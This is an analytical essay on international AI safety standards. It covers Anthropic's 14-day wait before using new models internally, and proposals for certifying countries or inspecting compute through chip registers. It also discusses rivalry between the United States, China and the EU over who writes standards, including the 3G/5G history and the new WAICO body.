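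These commitments came from talks with the White House, not from a customer's demand, which shows that developers can be pressured without a sale. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. If each company writes its own minimum standards, six auditors could also each approve a different level of care.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay the initial training of its next model shows how hard it would be to standardise restraint in research. The delay was for at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. No incident had prompted the delay, which was to give the company time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security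 of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The other step is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

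Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

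*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are broadly consistent, but any error in the forecasting model would affect both, so they don't confirm each other.

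For rivals to match even this small step, a standard would have to define when the waiting period begins. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model's initial training on 1 March and fine-tunes it until 1 April. If the wait starts on 1 March, it ends on 15 March, before the model is finished, and delays the laboratory's work almost not at all. If it starts on 1 April, researchers can't use the finished model until 15 April.

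annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting the clock when the developer sends an auditor the model's hash, a short code computed from its exact weights. The developer could continue training during the wait, but would have to register each later version it wanted to use. Since any change to the weights changes the hash, the auditor could tell whether the version in use was the one that had waited.

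A standard would also have to specify which models it covers. If it covered only models that advance the industry's frontier, a laboratory in third place might never have to wait. Under annawang's proposal, any version of a model must wait if it is substantially more capable than the last version to complete its wait. This prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by splitting a large improvement into small steps, but it requires laboratories to agree on how to measure capability. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models.

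While the developer waits, Anthropic's promise rules out only research aimed at improving capabilities, but an agent that speeds up the code for a safety experiment may also speed up work on the next model. A ban on all internal use except safety testing, which annawang proposes, would be simpler to check, though the company would give up more. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, such as when a developer needs a corrected model to stop one that is already causing harm.

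A hash identifies the version the developer registered, but does not prove that nobody used an unregistered one. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) describes a similar problem with safety tests, where outsiders can't confirm that the system an auditor examined is the one the company runs. An auditor would therefore need to see the company's computing records or place staff inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.

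In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. This rule would be easier to check, since outsiders would at least know which models were allowed. But it would give a company a reason to release a powerful model early, which could be worse than using it internally for a few more weeks.

Developers need an incentive to follow even a precise rule. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in the same practices. Competition for talented staff could therefore give AI developers an incentive that doesn't depend on sales. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own company, and applicants can't judge a waiting period unless someone has checked it.

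### Could standards speed research up?

Cihon expects standards to make research cheaper, which could intensify the race they are meant to calm. Such savings can be large. By the OECD's figures, a pesticide maker can avoid €18.8 million in repeated tests and spend the money on developing another product.

Cihon counts on enforced safety rules and greater trust to offset the faster research. He also replies that standards bodies will keep making AI development more efficient whether or not people concerned about safety take part. If those people stay away, research will still speed up, but with fewer safeguards. This is a good argument for joining the committees, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will outweigh the acceleration.

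A small gain in efficiency could cancel out the delay caused by a precaution. If common tools and formats made research 5% faster, a year-long project would finish about 17 days sooner, which is more than Anthropic's 14-day wait. Cihon's reply therefore works best if safety rules arrive as quickly as rules that make research easier, and so far they have not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already supporting a common protocol for connecting models to tools by December 2025, six months before the American project on frontier risks opened to participants.

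## Shared standards as a basis for oversight between states

A government that requires its laboratories to test AI models before using them will worry about countries that don't. Shared standards could ease that worry. Two governments might adopt identical rules, treat each other's rules as equivalent, accept each other's test results, or let outsiders inspect AI development on their territory. Each arrangement reduces a different burden on developers, and some give the other government very little assurance that models are being tested.

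### One model in two countries

A hypothetical Canadian developer wants to sell a model in both Canada and Japan. Each government requires a test of whether the model helps criminals break into computers. The test costs $2 million and takes six weeks. If the countries don't cooperate, the developer pays $4 million and waits 12 weeks if it takes the tests one after the other.

If Japan and Canada adopt identical rules, both might require that a model succeed in no more than 5% of the attacks in a particular test. The developer can then design one set of safeguards for both countries. But Japan may still insist that a Japanese laboratory run the test, and it learns nothing about whether Canada enforces the rule.

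Governments treat rules as equivalent when they judge that the rules protect people equally well despite differing in content. For example, Canada might require models to refuse requests for attack code, while Japan might require developers to check the identity of anyone who requests it. If Japan accepted the Canadian rule as equivalent, a developer that followed it wouldn't have to build an identity check. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade calls on governments to consider accepting foreign rules in this way, but each government decides for itself whether a rule is good enough. That judgement would be difficult to make for AI rules, because nobody has reliable figures on how many attacks each safeguard prevents.

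Under mutual recognition of tests, Japan would accept a Canadian laboratory's report as if a Japanese laboratory had written it. This would save the developer $2 million and six weeks if both countries required the same test. If the tests differed, the Canadian laboratory might have to run both. The OECD's system for chemical data avoids this problem by also standardizing the test methods. Countries that use the same test can still set different limits. If the limit were 5% in Canada and 2% in Japan, a model that succeeds in 3% of attacks would be legal in Canada but not in Japan.

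International inspectors would check that the model in use is the one the laboratory tested, and look for models the developer never submitted. Inspections would not reduce the burden on a Canadian developer, but they would give Japan evidence that does not come from the Canadian government or a Canadian company.

| Arrangement | What the developer saves | What Japan still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
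| Identical rules | Designing separate safeguards for each country | That Canada enforces the rule |
| Equivalent rules | Meeting a second set of requirements | That the Canadian rule protects people as well, and that Canada enforces it |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Up to $2 million and six weeks | That the Canadian laboratory is competent and honest, and tested the model now in use |
| International inspection | Nothing | That the inspectors found every relevant site |

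### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. The scheme has five steps:

1. States agree on minimum rules for civilian AI that could endanger public safety.
2. Each state writes the rules into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
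3. The new organisation examines the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the country if both are adequate.
4. Participating countries refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other essential inputs to those countries.

In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified itself. Punishing a violator normally hurts the country that does it, so each government waits for others to act. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But if a large market left, the other members would have to choose between keeping their certificates and trading with it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one such departure could lead to a cascade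 of others.

The scheme could cover research as well as products. As outlined, it would have national regulators license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use. A developer would therefore need permission before starting a large training run, even if it never planned to sell the model.

Their example of a threshold for licensing is 10²⁴ computing operations. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) used 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 times the lower threshold but a fifth of the higher one. Any threshold also has to change as training methods improve. If a new method cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold, a model that once required 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁵ and could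 escape the rule. The people who set the threshold need to know about such advances, which companies prefer to keep secret.

To protect these secrets, national regulators would deal with the companies, and the international organisation would mostly examine the regulators. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The organisation would therefore depend on what each government chooses to show it. The scheme also excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project to its defence ministry.

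### Aviation, shipping and finance

The proposal copies three existing systems. One is run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well countries oversee their airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but national regulators can restrict airlines from countries that fall short, as American regulators do. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

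The International Maritime Organization audits countries. It has no power to punish them, but ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to meet key standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, assesses a country's laws and whether the authorities apply them effectively. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks tend to treat transactions with those countries more cautiously.

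Trager and colleagues cite two trends as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries that complied with the task force's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

Neither figure isolates the effect of audits. Aircraft, radar and pilot training improved enormously after 1944, and some of that improvement would have happened without ICAO. The financial figure mainly measures whether countries have the required laws and institutions, not whether money laundering has fallen, which Trager and colleagues concede is hard to assess.

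An audit can change what a government does. In 2015 ICAO announced a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped those airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their operating certificates, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. In finance, the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on the task force's public list became more likely to make financing terrorism a crime. In both cases the audit mattered because airlines, banks or other governments acted on it.

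This fits a 2022 review of international treaties led by Steven Hoffman, which Trager and colleagues cite. The review found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

The same pressure may be harder to apply to AI. International airlines have to land in other countries and shipping companies have to use foreign ports, so officials there know whom to stop. But a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a valve. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make the advanced ones, so the export restrictions look more practical than the import restrictions.

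### Who would write the rules

Certification requires an agreed standard. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, suggests that government AI safety institutes could help write it because they have both technical staff and public authority. Fort compares three groups in which the institutes might work. The first consists of the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore.

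| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

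The ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements. Fort sees the groups as complementary. The signatories could agree on a text quickly and then submit it to SC 42, where the institutes would advise their countries' national bodies. Most institutes would need more staff and a wider mandate to do this.

Dividing the work like this is sensible, but it assigns safety thresholds to the group with the least legitimacy among non-members. Thresholds matter most when rivals need to coordinate, and China would have little reason to accept one that American allies had chosen without it. Incident plans are easier to share because a country can prepare for an accident without giving up any capability.

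Belfield goes further and proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would grow out of the institutes' work in five phases:

1. The institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. They share methods and results through their international network.
3. Governments use AI summits to turn the agreed practices into common safeguards.
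4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries and companies follow them, at first by comparing published documents with the rules.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

In this plan, a testing method becomes a standard when the institutes agree on its steps and their governments include it in domestic regulation. The network's joint exercises and its voluntary guidance on testing belong to the second phase.

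The agency Belfield proposes would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas the organisation Trager and colleagues propose would mainly assess regulators. Direct inspection makes it harder for a government to hide a violation, but it brings foreign inspectors closer to commercial and military secrets.

Access to advanced chips would be the incentive to join. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of these chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. The agreement would need only a few participants at first, because the supply chain depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

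Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival supply chains, and that countries might resent a system that gave others privileged access. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies than with China, which would leave out one of the countries whose conduct the members most want to check.

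The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, makes a more modest proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which was led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The paper calls for standards bodies to review AI safety standards regularly, and for major economies to begin recognising each other's test results and certificates for high-risk uses. It also suggests regular joint tests of the most advanced models, within a system centred on the United Nations.

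Researchers hope that recognising one another's tests will stop companies from moving to the countries with the weakest rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Recognition alone would not achieve this, because countries could still set different limits. It could also make weak laboratories more attractive to companies, because their approval would open other markets. Countries would need common requirements for laboratories before they could safely rely on one another's results. Regular joint tests would contribute more to oversight, because several governments would see the same evidence at the same time.

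Political support for an international body grew in 2026. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. In October, around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

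The heads of three leading American developers had published their own plans by July. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all supported independent testing and a body led by the United States. They disagreed about how large a role the American government should have, which leaves open who would control the body.

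### From shared measurements to binding limits

Supporters of standards can argue that countries that cannot accept a limit today may still agree on definitions and ways of measuring. The measurements then show how serious the danger is, specialists from rival countries learn to work together, and negotiators later have a unit in which to express a limit. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency's model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957.

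The protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised to cooperate on research and share data, but set no limits on the chemicals causing the damage. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to halve consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century, with more time for developing countries.

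The Montreal Protocol's limits relied on a shared measure that weighted each chemical by how much it damages ozone, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 counted as 100 and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 as 60. A country could choose which CFCs to cut as long as its weighted total fell. Measurement also later helped expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

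Other causes may explain much of the ozone treaties' success. British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months after states signed the Vienna Convention. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could expect to sell substitutes. American producers that faced rules at home also had reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. By contrast, a company asked to give up a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute to sell.

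Agreement on nuclear testing took far longer. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a worldwide network for detecting explosions, including seismographs to record vibrations in the ground. Governments then argued about how many on-site inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, but allowed them underground.

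A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two sides disputed the measurements. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.75 when an explosion becomes ten times more powerful. If the rock under one site carries vibrations so well that readings come out 0.3 too high, the estimated power is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like one of more than 370.

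American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and many seismologists thought the method overestimated Soviet tests because it relied too heavily on data from Nevada. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, with stronger verification. AI tests could lead to similar false accusations if one laboratory's prompts drew out more of a model's ability than another's.

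In 1996, 38 years after the Geneva meeting, states adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It still isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. In this case, technical cooperation produced good evidence without a binding ban.

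Technical work on biological weapons did not produce a monitoring system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but created no inspection system. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible ways to check compliance and concluded that some could be useful, especially in combination. States then negotiated over a binding protocol, and Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put secrets at risk without catching cheats, and the negotiations collapsed.

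These cases are too few and too different to show how often early technical agreement leads to limits, but they suggest that measurement helps most when governments already want a limit and the affected companies can accept it. An important similarity between frontier AI and the biological case is that inspectors would have to get close to valuable secrets.

### How would a state know that a rival complies?

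Even a perfectly precise standard only defines compliance. In the earlier example of two laboratories, an auditor with a good chance of catching violations made cheating unprofitable. Governments would have to create such an auditor and give it access, and a rival that intends to cheat has a strong incentive to refuse.

Checking what a country declares is not enough, because an AI laboratory could submit ten models for testing, pass every test and hide an eleventh. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iraq. It was already inspecting the country's declared nuclear sites when secret facilities came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later began to consider information from national intelligence services, while keeping its ability to judge independently whether that information was true.

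*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them and technical means of checking compliance. Standards can supply much of the detail in the rules. For the technical checks, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries first have to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "our models are safe" is too broad to check, but inspectors could be able to check that nobody at a site trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations between January and June.

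Computing power is a convenient basis for these claims because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. An undeclared data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take less than 12 days. An annual inspection could easily miss a training run that short. Inspectors would also need to know where nearly all the chips were, since a visit to one site can't rule out training at another.

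A register could track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Belfield suggests that reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to start one, although it would miss chips made outside their supply chains. Inspectors could also send a chip a coded message that only it can answer and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take two milliseconds there and back, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. The test helps locate the chip but does not show what it is computing.

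Other methods would test claims about the computation itself, ideally without revealing the model or its data. Shih and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They also call for research that both sides can trust. Each government would need to be confident that the other had not tampered with a monitoring device and that the device was not sending secrets abroad.

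In-person inspection is the most familiar option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as ready to use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest auditing the paper discusses would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed it said it was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

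Governments could gain experience by checking chip exports before they attempt a wider agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as a chance to test mechanisms that later agreements could use. It treats on-site inspection as established but invasive, while remote video inspection would be intrusive mainly during setup. An exporter can make such checks a condition of sale, but no country can impose that condition on a rival that makes its own chips.

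Governments must also decide how to respond once a violation is detected. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a response. Other states could restrict trade, as the certification proposal suggests, if they were willing to bear the cost. They would have to act quickly, because a country could finish training a prohibited model while diplomats were still discussing the evidence.

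## Rivalry between governments over who writes the standards

Any system of oversight between states needs a shared standard. Two governments can both want such a standard and still fail to agree on one, because each would prefer its own to be adopted.

### Choosing between two standards

Suppose two blocs of countries, A and B, have each drafted a standard for testing AI models. If both adopt A's draft, companies in A can keep their current tests, while companies in B have to change theirs. A values this result at 3 and B values it at 2. If both adopt B's draft, A values the result at 2 and B values it at 3. If each bloc uses its own standard, each values the result at s.

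| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 3, 2 | s, s |
| A uses B's standard | s, s | 2, 3 |

As long as s is below 2, neither bloc gains by abandoning a shared standard, which makes it a network standard in Cihon's sense. The blocs' conflict is over which standard to share. If a safety standard is costly, they can also face the two laboratories' problem, because after choosing the standard they have to stop each other from cheating.

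A bloc will accept the other's standard only if s is below 2. Even then, it may hold out in the hope that the other gives way. If s is 1, then in the equilibrium where neither bloc knows what the other will do, each insists on its own standard two-thirds of the time. They end up with different standards five times out of nine, and each can expect a value of about 1.67, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's standard at once. A committee with settled rules for proposals and votes can help them avoid this outcome.

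The value of s depends largely on the size of a bloc's home market, because a company with enough customers at home loses less if its products don't meet foreign standards. Suppose going alone is worth 2.5 to A, which has a large market, but only 1 to B. A will refuse B's standard, since 2.5 is more than 2, but B will accept A's, so the bloc with the larger market sets the standard. If both markets are large, neither bloc will accept the other's standard. With an s of 2.3 each, for example, they would agree only on a compromise, such as a mixed standard worth 2.5 to both. If s is above 2.5, they will reject that compromise too.

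### From rival 3G systems to one 5G standard

In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) approved five radio technologies for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. European and Japanese companies backed WCDMA, while the American company Qualcomm promoted CDMA2000. China had its own system, TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens of Germany.

China's market was large enough to support a separate mobile phone system, TD-SCDMA, but hardly any foreign operator used it, so manufacturers made fewer phones for it. In January 2009 the government assigned the system to China Mobile, which had more customers than any other operator in the world. Apple did not sell iPhones for China Mobile's network until January 2014, more than four years after its competitor China Unicom began selling them.

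For 5G, companies from all the main regions worked on one standard in 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organisations, including American, Chinese and European ones. They finished the first version in December 2017. By then equipment makers sold to operators around the world, and separate designs would have raised their costs, so s in the game had fallen.

The companies still had to compromise. In 2016 Huawei and Qualcomm supported different methods of correcting transmission errors. The committee chose Qualcomm's preferred method for users' data and Huawei's for control signals. Companies didn't always side with their own country. In 2018 Chinese internet users attacked Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, for backing Qualcomm's preferred method in an early round.

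Patents were one reason the choice mattered. If a standard requires a patented method, everyone who follows the standard needs a licence from the patent's owner. Companies in 3GPP promise to license such patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but they can still charge. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 per 5G phone. A manufacturer that sold 200 million 5G phones a year could owe Huawei up to $500 million a year, though one with valuable patents of its own could negotiate a lower payment.

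The American restrictions on Huawei show how a government can weaken its own companies' position in standards committees. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to the organisations it names. Writing a standard involves exchanging technical information with the other participants, so American companies were unsure whether they could legally take part in meetings with Huawei, and some held back. In June 2020 the department allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the permission to other listed organisations. These rules matter for AI because the list also includes SenseTime and iFlytek, two Chinese AI companies that take part in standards work.

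The United States, Britain, Australia and others kept Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks. They shared a 5G standard with China but did not trust a Chinese company to supply the equipment. Governments could similarly agree on how to test AI models and still refuse to let their ministries use models from a rival country.

The comparison with telephony is limited, because phones have to connect to foreign networks, while a chatbot tested under one country's rules works just as well if another country uses different ones. Having different standards is therefore probably less harmful for AI safety tests than it was for telephony, which makes agreement harder. Protocols that let AI agents communicate with one another are more like telephone standards.

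### China's standards and its new organisation

China's government presents its work on standards as a service to other countries that turns Chinese industrial experience into "global public goods", as Xinhua reports. Chinese companies also have a commercial interest. At a meeting in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei, Alibaba and others discussed Chinese AI companies' difficulty meeting foreign standards, and participants concluded that standards had become critical to entering markets abroad. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes the meeting in its *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).

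The Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 wants to turn more Chinese standards into international ones, submit more proposals, and take leading roles in work on governance, trustworthiness and data, according to SESEC (2025). It also wants China to adopt more international standards.

The official count of 78 international AI standards led by China does not separate finished standards from projects. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gives some examples. At least four are published: ISO/IEC 5259-4 on data quality, the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance, and two on water management. A standard on running smart cities, with experts from 16 countries, is only an approved project. If all five belong to the 78, the status of the other 73 is unclear.

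The Chinese state supports this work more directly than Western governments usually do. Fuchs's *Cooperation and contestation* describes subsidies and numerical targets for submitting proposals. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, argues that reforms in 2018 strengthened China's state-centred system. China also promotes its national standards abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas investment and infrastructure. By the end of 2021 it had 44 standards agreements with 36 countries. Each country that adopts Chinese standards enlarges the market where those standards apply, so China can achieve more without the United States or the EU.

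In July 2025 China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement bases the organisation on the purposes of the UN Charter and on "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). President Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South" in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

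Besides China, the first countries to sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) by the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The organisation was still being set up.

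The role of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in standards is uncertain. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions. But in November China's foreign ministry emphasised practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. WAICO might help its members use ISO standards, promote Chinese ones or write its own. It would compete directly with the existing standards bodies only if it wrote its own.

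### The United States and its unpublished tests

American governments have traditionally left standards to companies, arguing that engineers choose better designs without government direction and that open competition rewards the best technology. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) notes that the 2023 national strategy called good-faith work on technical merits the "lifeblood" of standards bodies. The strategy also aimed for standards that reflect American values, and a plan for implementing it included incentives for taking part in standards work. The American approach therefore differs from China's partly in degree.

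The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more openly competitive. According to the plan, many international bodies have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs American officials to use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

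The administration has turned to security agencies for its own testing of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The order asks developers to give the government access to models above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the tests and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the partners.

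Officials then negotiated with companies over benchmarks, timetables and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the text, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

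Some secrecy is reasonable, just as evaluators withhold other sensitive test questions. But foreign laboratories can't follow a secret standard, and foreign governments can't compare it with their own. Secrecy also affects competition at home. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right is calling for publication, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received.

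Foreign users have already lost access to American models in the absence of an agreed review process. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned only on 30 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a trusted, standardised way to evaluate security concerns, and wants Congress to create a review agency whose findings allies could eventually recognise. Until a process like this exists, a country that depends on American models has a reason to support standards and suppliers that the US government does not control.

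### The EU and countries with less influence

The EU treats standards as a way to protect its values and its single market, and gives some of them legal effect. Its 2022 strategy gave public authorities a larger role than the American approach does, and Barrett notes that it included a central hub to guide member countries' work. Under a legal change the same year, only national delegates in European standards bodies may decide on standards the Commission requests, which limits the influence of foreign companies. The Commission's decision not to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act fits the two-bloc game, since a market of about 450 million people can support its own standard.

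The EU and the United States have tried to work together, but according to a description Barrett cites, their system for sharing information about standards is little more than an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful". The two are allies, so political rivalry with China can't be the only obstacle to common standards.

Many other countries object to choosing between rules that someone else wrote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Barrett's figures support the complaint. In 2023, OECD members held 84% of the leadership posts in ISO's committees and working groups. Countries outside the OECD, apart from China, held 4.5%, up from 1% in 1998. At IEC, these countries' share of committee secretariats fell from 2% to 1% between 2012 and 2024.

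China's rise has done little to give other developing countries more influence. Joining WAICO may give them training, access to technology and a role in founding an institution. Members don't have to leave ISO or ITU, so joining is weak evidence that a country prefers Chinese standards.

### Who is missing from each forum

Each forum leaves out someone whose agreement matters.

| Forum | Who makes the decisions | Who is absent |
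|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through SC 42 | National bodies, with one vote each | More than half of ISO's members; the EU has no vote as a bloc |
| ITU | Governments | Almost no government, but companies have no formal vote |
| NAAIMES, the measurement network | Ten members' government institutes | China, Russia and most developing countries |
| WAICO | Member governments | The United States, Britain and all EU countries, judging by the signatories up to the end of July 2026 |

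Of the three forums, only the older two, ISO/IEC and ITU, include both the United States and China. In ISO and IEC, specialists can work on a narrow technical problem without their governments endorsing each other's policies. ITU has broader membership, but governments take part more directly in its meetings. NAAIMES can work faster because its members are few and mostly allied, but this also reduces its legitimacy in China.

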